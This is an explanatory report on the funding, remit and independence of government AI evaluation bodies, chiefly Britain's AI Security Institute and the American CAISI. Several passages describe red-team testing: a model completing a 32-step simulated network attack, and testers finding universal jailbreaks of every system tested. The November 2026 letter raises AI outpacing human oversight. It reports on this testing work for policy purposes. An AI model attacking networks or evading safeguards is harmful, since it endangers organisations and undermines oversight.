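# Funding and mandate design for government AI evaluation bodies

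## What government AI evaluation bodies do and what a focus on evidence means

Government AI evaluation bodies are public units that mainly test advanced AI systems, or develop such tests, and report the results. The British and American governments announced the first two in November 2023. The British body is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American body opened as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Japan, Singapore, Canada and France have similar bodies. The European Union does comparable work inside its AI Office, which also enforces EU law on AI.

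Most government AI evaluation bodies have an evidence function, meaning they produce findings that other people use to make decisions, but do not set or enforce rules. How well a body keeps to that function depends on its funding, its incentives and its remit (the tasks and subjects its government tells it to cover or avoid).

### From a question to a reported result

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. AISI's spring 2026 cyber test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, illustrates the steps of an evaluation.

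AISI tested whether the model could carry out a complete attack on a company's network without human help. Short exercises cannot show this because they test one skill at a time, while a real attack chains dozens of moves across many machines. In a "capture-the-flag" task, for example, a model only has to break into a prepared target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, which AISI estimated would take a human about 20 hours. The testers gave the model access to the network, directed it to attack, allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and ran ten attempts.

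The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had finished once. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. It failed on a second simulation, built around industrial control systems, but AISI warned against reading much into this because the model had got stuck on the ordinary office-network part. The simulations differed from real networks in that they had no active defenders, lacked defensive software that real companies often run, and carried no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small and weakly defended networks once someone had gained entry, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI advised organisations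 to install security updates, control access and keep logs.

Such results quickly become outdated. According to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, AISI tested a newer version of the same model a month later. It completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten.

AISI also tests safeguards by measuring how long its testers need to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but the testers still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. These figures come from AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stresses that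 the report was "not intended to make policy recommendations". In practice, a large part of focusing on evidence is publishing a measurement, the conditions behind it and the limits on what anyone may infer from it, and leaving the decision to others.

### Why governments wanted their own testers

In 2023 companies carried out most tests of the most advanced AI systems themselves. AISI's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), objected that these tests followed no common standard of quality and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. It added that national security tests require sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, and that the public needed external testing free of commercial pressure. Another reason was that ministers could not write effective rules for a technology they did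 not understand. *AI Safety Institutes* (Variengien and Martinet, 2024) gave largely the same reasons for the institutes other countries were then setting up.

Another aim was to base an often speculative argument on evidence. If people feared that models would help with cyberattacks or resist human control, the AI Safety Institute wrote on its first anniversary, "then let's measure that risk".

The founding paper left it to others to act on AISI's measurements. AISI would not be a regulator, determine government regulation, certify any system as safe or bear responsibility for decisions to release one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a system's capabilities, which is a good reason for a testing body not to issue certificates.

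### The traits of the first institutes

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) gives the fullest early description of these bodies. It compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and finds that all three were technical bodies inside government with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI. None had regulatory power, meaning they could not legally compel, license, restrict or fine a company.

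By their account, each trait had a practical use. Technical work at the frontier helped attract well-known researchers, including Paul Christiano in the United States and Geoffrey Irving in Britain. Being inside government probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since companies that refused could expect stricter rules later, and it may have let them obtain sensitive information from other agencies. The safety mandate kept the institutes from becoming responsible for everything involving AI, much of which ministries for health, transport or education could handle better. Having no regulatory power spared them procedure and political conflict, which helped them stay small and quick.

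In October 2024, there was little track record against which to check these reasons for the design. The institutes were less than a year old, and only the British one had published substantial evaluation results. Companies gave access to their models voluntarily, and Araujo and colleagues noted press reports, which AISI denied, that companies had failed to cooperate with it. They treated the EU AI Office as a different kind of institution because it combines evaluation with the regulation of a whole market. They called their account a simplified snapshot, and later sections describe what has changed since.

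### Growth in budget and growth in remit

An evaluation body can grow in two ways that are often confused in public debate. Budget growth means more money or staff for the same kind of work, while remit growth means new kinds of task or subject, with or without more money.

In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the money was to support the institute's testing and research. But a new task, using AI to detect and track biological threats, went to a separate laboratory with £100 million of its own. The two bodies' work may still overlap, because AISI already tests what models can do in biology and the government had not yet published details of the laboratory's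 remit.

AISI's remit grew in February 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave it a new criminal misuse team, to work jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry). Among other subjects, the team was to study the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images and explore ways of preventing it. The same announcement also narrowed the remit by taking bias and freedom of speech out of the institute's focus, although the founding paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among its first priorities. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said at the time that the institute's work "won't change". Comparing the lists of tasks before and after is therefore a better way to detect remit growth than relying on a minister's description of the change.

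### Four ways of losing focus

A body that takes on regulation has to apply rules, hear objections and defend its decisions, and companies may become less willing to tell its testers about unreleased models. This matters most where the body relies on companies voluntarily letting it test models before release. Araujo and colleagues thought that leaving enforcement to other agencies made cooperation easier, but allowed that rules might be technically sounder if one body had both the expertise and the regulatory power. Taking on regulation could plausibly weaken the evidence a body gathers, but this has not been established.

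If a body must also encourage the use of the products it tests, it has a reason to prefer reassuring results. Britain separated the two jobs when it created AISI out of an earlier government taskforce. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reported that the taskforce's work on new public-sector uses of AI and on national AI capability stayed in the ministry. The separation was never complete. AISI's founding paper predicted that safer AI would lead to wider adoption, and in February 2025 ministers announced AISI's new name together with an agreement with Anthropic on economic growth.

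A clearer case of drift comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses the American centre. In May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations. The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) reports that the new name reflected expanded goals, including innovation and adoption. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* lists the use of US-developed AI among those goals. But the consortium is separate from the centre that tests models, and FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that it had published no record of its meetings or accomplishments. The change is therefore evidence of the direction NIST's leaders chose, but it does not show that any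 test result was softened.

Each new subject needs its own specialists, and a body that covers too many subjects thinly may produce no finding that a sceptical company or minister has to take seriously. Bodies tend to be asked to take on more subjects when they are doing well. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* reports that at the end of November 2026 the British government said AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and opened its expertise to other countries. However, some critics of the first institutes complained that concentrating on safety tests neglected bias and fairness, and others that it neglected national competitiveness.

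An evaluation body may be unable to report findings because it lacks the money to run tests or because political control keeps the results from being released. Both concerns now apply to the American centre. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader in early November 2026 and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that the centre's staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials were to be transferred there. Neither article establishes why publication stopped. Lack of money, turnover and an instruction to stop are all possible reasons.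 Some observers expect the closer tie to the White House to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to every body in the sections that follow.

- What may the body do? This covers its remit, its powers, and whether it has a statutory footing (an existence and duties set by an act of the legislature) or depends on a minister's decision.
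- Who pays, and for how long?
- Who controls publication, that is, who decides whether, when and in what form findings become public?
- Who acts on the findings, and does anyone have a duty to respond to them?

In late 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) is allowed to test and do research but has no statutory power. It is funded by the state. In June 2026, before the October addition, its website listed funding of £66 million a year and named the science ministry as its host. By 18 November, the government's page for AISI placed it in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister.

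AISI's findings become public in different ways. It regularly issues its own test reports, such as the one on Mythos Preview, but its letter briefing the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on growing risks became public on 30 November because he asked AISI to publish it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that AISI wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and that Burnham quoted its belief, which AISI called highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traced his warning to AISI's measurements, which showed that the length of cyber task that AI could complete unaided had been doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every five months or less. Burnham was not obliged to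 act, but he responded with a cabinet committee on AI and a proposal for an international agreement.

People disagree about whether an evaluation body should be confined to providing evidence, and some argue that findings without powers change little. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, an opinion piece of December 2025, called for AISI to become the regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, a parliamentary release of September 2026, noted that developers deal with AISI voluntarily and that British regulators cannot test a system before its release or block the release. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a Commons committee made the same complaint in November 2026 but recommended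 that ministers decide what risk is acceptable, a new and separate regulator enforce the limits, and AISI continue to supply the technical evidence.

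## The United Kingdom: large funding and a remit narrowed by ministers

AISI grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in May 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. The three agreed to give the government early access to their newest models so that a group of experts could test them, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025), which appears to be a translation of TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). No law required them to give this access, and that was still the case in late 2026. Ministers decide AISI's budget and tasks, but its access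 to unreleased models depends on the companies' consent.

### Reconciling the budget figures

The government gave £100 million to the taskforce that Sunak turned into AISI in November 2023. According to ПульсХаб, that was about ten times the budget of the American institute founded at the same time. The £100 million was a starting grant, so it is a poor guide to yearly spending. The best official figure for yearly spending is the £66 million per financial year that the AI Security Institute listed on its website in June 2026, alongside unspecified "long-term resourcing commitments".

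Press reports have also put AISI's funding at £240 million in 2025 and, more recently, at £360 million in total. The £240 million cannot be an annual budget, because AISI says it receives £66 million a year. It makes sense as a multi-year sum, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. The £360 million equals the £240 million plus the £120 million that the government announced in October 2026, so it is most likely a running total, and adding the October money to it would count that money twice. It is unclear whether the £240 million includes the £100 million from 2023.

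10 Downing Street said the October Budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, "on top of £200m at the last Spending Review", in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. That £200 million is less than the £240 million reported for AISI alone, although it supposedly paid for a wider group of tasks. The two figures must cover different things or different years, but Downing Street gave no breakdown to show which.

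The value of the new £120 million to AISI depends on how many years it has to cover, which neither The Straits Times nor Eastern Eye reported. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent. The budget would nearly triple if AISI spent it all in a single year, but AISI would struggle to hire permanent specialists with one-year funding.

AISI also has resources beyond its cash budget of £66 million a year. It has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion, through the national AI Research Resource and a supercomputing programme. Testing an advanced model takes a great deal of computing, so a body with the same cash but no such access could do much less.

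### Staff and where they come from

In 2024 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that its technical team had more than 30 researchers. By June 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy, operations and strategy teams. Its annual budget is equivalent to £660,000 for each of 100 technical staff, so much of the money presumably goes on other staff, contractors, equipment and grants. AISI says it can mobilise more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers.

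AISI describes itself as a start-up inside government, and it recruits senior staff from the companies it tests, from universities and from the intelligence services. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, led OpenAI's governance team. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in June 2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Henry de Zoete had replaced him as director by September, and by late November Nate Burnikell was also a director.

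People who have built AI models know where to look for weaknesses, and companies may find it easier to trust them with unreleased work. TIME's feature presented the move into government as an escape from the conflicts of interest that safety researchers face inside a company. But staff can also go back to industry, and a tester who hopes for a job at a company has a reason to treat it gently. There is no public evidence that this has affected an AISI result, but Parliament has started to worry about people moving between government and industry. In a September 2026 letter to the minister, published by UK Parliament, the chair of the Commons science committee objected to Matt Clifford accepting a global lobbying role. Clifford was a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister and still chaired a government research agency.

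### Did the 2025 renaming change the work?

Peter Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. Ten days later he gave Parliament two rather different explanations for it. In a written statement headed "AI Security Institute", he told both Houses that the name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the change brought AISI into line with public expectations and that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". At the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute wrote that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit".

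A comparison of the subjects AISI covered before and after February 2025 shows how much changed.

| Subject | Before February 2025 | Kyle's instructions | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | AISI tested models for both | Keep | AISI still tests models for both |
| Loss of human control | AISI studied it | Keep, as a risk of "tomorrow" | Research on alignment, control and autonomy |
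| Bias and discrimination | Among the first priorities | Leave to the ministry | Absent from AISI's list of research areas |
| Misinformation and influence on opinion | In the 2023 remit | Stay out of freedom of speech | Research on "human influence" |
| Fraud, child sexual abuse material and other crime | No dedicated team | New team with the Home Office | "Criminal misuse" is in the research agenda |

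Kyle was right about the core of AISI's work. By May 2024, AISI had published results on models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, their ability to act as agents, and their safeguards, and it was still testing all of these in 2026. He was wrong about the less central work, where AISI lost one subject and gained another.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) no longer covers freedom of speech, but some of its work still relates to misinformation. It studies how AI systems could shift people's views and reduce their autonomy. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a set of text and speech tests in five languages that check whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. This kind of work probably survived the new remit because it measures how systems behave towards people and does not require AISI to judge which opinions are acceptable.

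There is a good case for excluding bias, which made AISI's remit clearer. To measure bias, a tester has to choose a standard of fair treatment, and people disagree about both the standard and the measurement. An evaluation body that stays out of such disputes can more easily persuade its critics to accept its other results. But the exclusion probably left a gap in the evidence. As alternatives, Kyle pointed to his ministry's work on AI assurance, which promotes safe adoption, and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people who develop remedies for bias. As he described them, neither would have a government tester measure bias in unreleased models.

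Kyle also told Onwurah that he had ordered AISI to be at the forefront of testing both open and closed models, whatever their country of origin. Developers of open models publish the files needed to run them, so AISI can test those models without permission, including models from countries that have no agreement with Britain. The order was a sensible addition, but it was still a politician deciding what AISI tests. A later minister could just as easily order AISI not to test a particular country's or company's models, and only a statutory footing would prevent that.

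### The October 2026 package

The government announced the extra £120 million for AISI on 24 October 2026, along with money for several other projects. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web runs on. Eastern Eye listed the following sums.

| Recipient | Public money | Task |
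|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120 million | Testing and research on advanced models |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | Identifying and tracking biological threats |
| Biological surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million | Preparing for priority pathogens |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV) | £70 million | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
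| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Strengthening cyber defences with AI agents |

These items add up to £415 million, and AISI's share is a little under 30 per cent. The government set up separate bodies for the other work, although AISI already had specialists in biology and cyberattacks. This spared AISI two jobs that differ in kind from evaluation. A vulnerability centre has to search real systems continuously and make sure that someone repairs them. If it misses a flaw and a hospital's systems fail, people will look for someone to blame. Managers under that pressure would tend to move staff off long-term tests in emergencies. The government also had existing work outside AISI to build on. AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in October, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, that the government's central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses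 from 50 days to eight, and that advanced AI had helped find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities in two government pilots.

So the package protected AISI's focus, at least formally. But it may make recruitment harder, because few people can judge whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, and the new laboratory will want to hire many of the same people as AISI. The laboratory's remit also overlaps with AISI's, since it includes identifying biological risks from more powerful AI systems. If the laboratory builds its own tests of new models, two public bodies will be asking the same companies for access and may give ministers conflicting results. If it uses AISI's findings to decide what to watch for, the division of labour could work well. AISI already has a partnership of that sort with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research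 arm, on models' capabilities in sciences with both civilian and military uses.

OpenAI and Anthropic offered up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of their AI systems) to support the biosecurity work. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company, are to contribute expertise and research support. The credits are nominally worth twice the laboratory's public funding, but Eastern Eye linked them to the wider biosecurity initiative, so the laboratory's share is uncertain. Credits are also worth less to the government than cash because they buy only the donor's products, at prices the donor sets.

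On the reported terms, none of the credits go to AISI, so it takes no gift worth millions from the companies whose models it tests. This is an advantage of keeping the two bodies separate. The laboratory is in a weaker position because, once its researchers have built their methods around two companies' models, switching would be expensive, and the companies could decline to renew the credits. That would matter little if the laboratory only tracked pathogens, but a good deal if ministers asked it whether a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic was safe to release.

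### What AISI publishes and what it shares privately

AISI publishes only some of its findings. ПульсХаб reported in January 2025 that AISI had tested 16 models and rarely published the results. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* later counted 22 models, 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards and more than 62,000 harmful responses, but only two detailed reports on named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other results were anonymous, so readers could learn that every model was vulnerable but not which company had done worst.

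The Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 filled part of the gap by showing how models as a group had changed. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, their success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9 per cent in 2023 to around 50 per cent in 2025, the year a model first completed a cyber task that calls for up to ten years of human experience. Models could finish hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent two years earlier. AISI also saw early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that these appeared only in tightly controlled experiments and that no model spontaneously behaved harmfully. Detailed results on a named model, such as those on Mythos Preview in 2026, let outsiders check more than these combined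 figures do.

Some secrecy is unavoidable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) states in its research agenda that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. A complete biology test, for instance, could show a malicious reader which steps matter. Even the charts in AISI's Trends Report are based on representative subsets of its tasks. But secrecy also makes AISI's usefulness hard to judge. It reports weaknesses privately to developers so that they can fix them before release, and outsiders seldom learn whether they did. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and had used it to identify risks in advance, but he did not have to name any risk that had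 been removed as a result.

Ministers generally turn AISI's findings into advice. On 15 April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, and the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis sent business leaders an open letter about the cyber threat from new AI models. They warned that models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in systems (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026, *AI cyber threats*). AISI had supplied measurements of that ability.

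AISI has been slower to answer to Parliament. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete on 7 September 2026 that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date when members would be away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) wrote that public institutions should not work with Parliament this way, and demanded an answer by 15 September. This may have been only poor scheduling, but a committee that wants to know what AISI has found depends largely on AISI's cooperation.

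The Prime Minister had a much more direct route, because in the first half of 2026 Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham's predecessor. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology quoted her under both titles in its release on the Trends Report. Both sources that describe her two roles date from before Burnham took office in July.

Leung told The Star that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moved compared with the governments that had to respond. A scientist with access to the Prime Minister can cut that delay, but the jobs of technology chief and adviser call for different kinds of judgement. A technology chief helps decide what to measure and how confidently to report it. An adviser has to recommend a course of action, sometimes on thin evidence, and then has a stake in whether it looks right. If the same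 person does both, a sceptic can ask whether the policy influenced the choice of tests, although no one has shown that it did. Appointing two people who meet regularly would remove that question and keep most of the speed.

### The dispute over access in September 2026

In early September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report in the Commons, and Burnham answered in general terms that AI brought both risks and solutions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The Cabinet Office replied that Britain had the best-funded institute of its kind in the world and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. De Zoete then confirmed in a letter to Byrne's committee that AISI did not have the model, Mythos 5.1, and explained that Anthropic had not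 given any organisation outside the United States access to it.

On 24 September Politico reported that the reason was a White House request that OpenAI and Anthropic keep new models from AISI until the American government had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior official and another person, both unnamed. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* noted that the White House and both companies had not immediately replied to questions. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg. The evidence for the request is therefore fairly good, although nobody had confirmed it on the record.

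The American official told Politico that Washington wanted time to secure its own systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The explanation is plausible, because a government that learns of a model able to break into computer systems would want to repair its own before foreign testers, even friendly ones, get access to the model. But if the policy covered every model, either American officials had finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI tested it or OpenAI did not follow the policy, and the reports do not establish which.

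The request forced the companies to choose between disappointing AISI and annoying the White House, as Enikos' *ΗΠΑ* observed in its account of the Politico story. The White House could do them far more harm. Earlier in the year, the American government had barred Anthropic from releasing its newest models to any foreign national. Anthropic said it was working with the government to give more partners at home and abroad access to Mythos 5.1 as soon as possible. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted the September episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

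De Zoete argued that AISI did not depend on any one model, telling the committee that its relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". This is a fair defence of AISI's work on capabilities, because leading companies tend to reach similar levels within months of each other, and testing one strong model gives a reasonable idea of the next. The argument is weak for safeguards. In its own release on the Trends Report, the ministry stressed that protection against misuse varied from company to company, so a tester cannot learn how well Anthropic protects Mythos 5.1 by attacking GPT-6 Astra.

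By 12 October the government considered the problem solved or nearly solved. Narayan said in a speech at Imperial College London that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited several weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, including talks at a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. But the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so AISI's testing of a Google model does not show that the request had lapsed. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reported that the announcement did not specify all the models under test. Narayan cautioned that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology," you have to be clear-eyed about how permanent any outcome is.

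More money could not have solved this problem. AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 even though it had a hundred technical staff and more funding than any comparable body. A British law might not have helped either, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain, so Parliament would have had little leverage to require a test. AISI can always examine open models, and closed ones once they go on sale in Britain. It needs consent from both the developer and the American government to examine a model that stays inside the United States.

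### The letter of November 2026

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, on 30 November 2026. That afternoon, at his request, AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), signed by its directors. The letter's web address contains the date 29 November, and Burnham had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis on 28 November. The dates suggest that AISI wrote the letter with the hearing in mind, but they do not prove it.

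Some of the directors' claims rest on firmer evidence than others. The claim closest to observation is that AI companies already use their own systems to help build the next ones. AISI is well placed to know this because it deals with these companies daily. The directors concluded from this trend that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is an interpretation, since a company can automate much of its research and still depend on people for the hardest parts.

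The directors also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. This is a finding about the state of knowledge, which an evaluation body is well qualified to give, and does not mean that the techniques will fail. Anyone who disagrees can answer it by producing the evidence. According to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, the directors also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might become available only after it had begun.

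The evidence is weaker for the prediction that AI could outpace human oversight, which the directors labelled highly uncertain. AISI's published measurements give it some support. ITPro reports that the strongest models released since February had improved even faster than the earlier doubling times implied. But those measurements cover cyber tasks. A model that can carry out longer attacks is more capable, but the length of an attack does not measure how well people can supervise the model. The directors had to use their judgement to draw a conclusion about oversight from these results.

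The passages that Reuters, Politico and ITPro reported contain no call for a law, a treaty or a pause. The proposals came from Burnham, who asked for international agreement on four principles: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI must serve the public good. He wanted the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt these principles in a "Manchester Compact". He also cited evidence from outside AISI. The National Cyber Security Centre had recorded more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and he suspected that AI had played a part in a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which the government was still investigating.

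The letter therefore still presented evidence rather than recommending action, though it came closer to a recommendation than the Trends Report had a year earlier. Warning about where events may lead "on the current course" implies that the course should change, and warning that proof may come too late is an argument against waiting for it. The directors could hardly have avoided this. If they believed that control might be lost and had told the Prime Minister only about cyber scores, they would have withheld what he most needed to know. They did mark the belief as uncertain, but they would have helped readers more by attaching a probability or a date to it, so that others could later check their judgement.

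Burnham's control over publication is a greater weakness. He released a letter that supported what he was about to propose. A Prime Minister could withhold a letter that undermined his policy, and no rule would oblige AISI to publish it.

The follow-up may also take AISI further from providing evidence than the letter did. Burnham is offering companies AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models, and AISI still has to publish the promised details of international standards. Standards require technical knowledge, and AISI has more of it than most ministries. But writing a standard means deciding how much risk is acceptable, which the founding paper of 2023 left to others. If governments adopt the principle of independent checks, AISI will be an obvious candidate to carry them out, and it would then be testing companies against rules it helped to write.

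## The United States: a small budget, many tasks and no control over publication

The American center is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. No act of Congress sets out the center's duties, so a Commerce Secretary can change its name and tasks with a press release. Howard Lutnick did so in June 2025, when he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that the new center would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

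### What the center is told to do

Lutnick made CAISI the main point of contact in government for AI companies and gave it six tasks.

| Task in the June 2025 statement | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidance |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks, such as cyber, biological and chemical ones | Evaluation |
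| Assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Evaluation and market analysis |
| Look for security flaws, backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Evaluation |
| Develop test methods and run tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies | Evaluation and coordination |
| Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and ensure American dominance of international standards | Promotion |

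Most of this is ordinary work for an evaluation body, but opposing foreign regulation is unusual because it commits the center to a position on what governments should do about the products it tests. Foreign officials who receive a reassuring CAISI result on an American model could reasonably ask whether the center was lobbying them.

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the Trump administration also instructed NIST, including CAISI, to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that standards and response frameworks cover failures of AI systems (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). It asked CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, and to publish its findings where appropriate. The center has taken on smaller jobs as well. According to NIST, it agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods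 and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI systems at the point of purchase.

The renaming in autumn 2026 barely changed the remit. On 24 November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed the same six tasks in nearly the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

### Ten, eleven or fifteen million dollars

Congress passed the 2026 spending law for NIST in January. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement that explains how agencies must use the money. The statement sets aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, and "up to" $10 million for work through CAISI, which therefore has no guaranteed minimum.

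Sources give at least three figures for the center's 2026 budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), gives $11 million without explaining the extra million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan that the center is spending over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps federal agencies update their technology.

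The $15 million is the best estimate of what CAISI could spend in 2026, though CAISI can probably count on only the $10 million. A two-year loan can pay for computing or contractors, but it is a poor basis for offering permanent jobs.

The loan also explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. Transformer counted it and reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The Associated Press, in an article published by ABC News, did not count it and reports about eight times. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

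Despite its small budget, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. But lack of money probably limits how deeply it can test. Transformer notes that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence, since CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies did not publish, particularly if it found them in classified tests.

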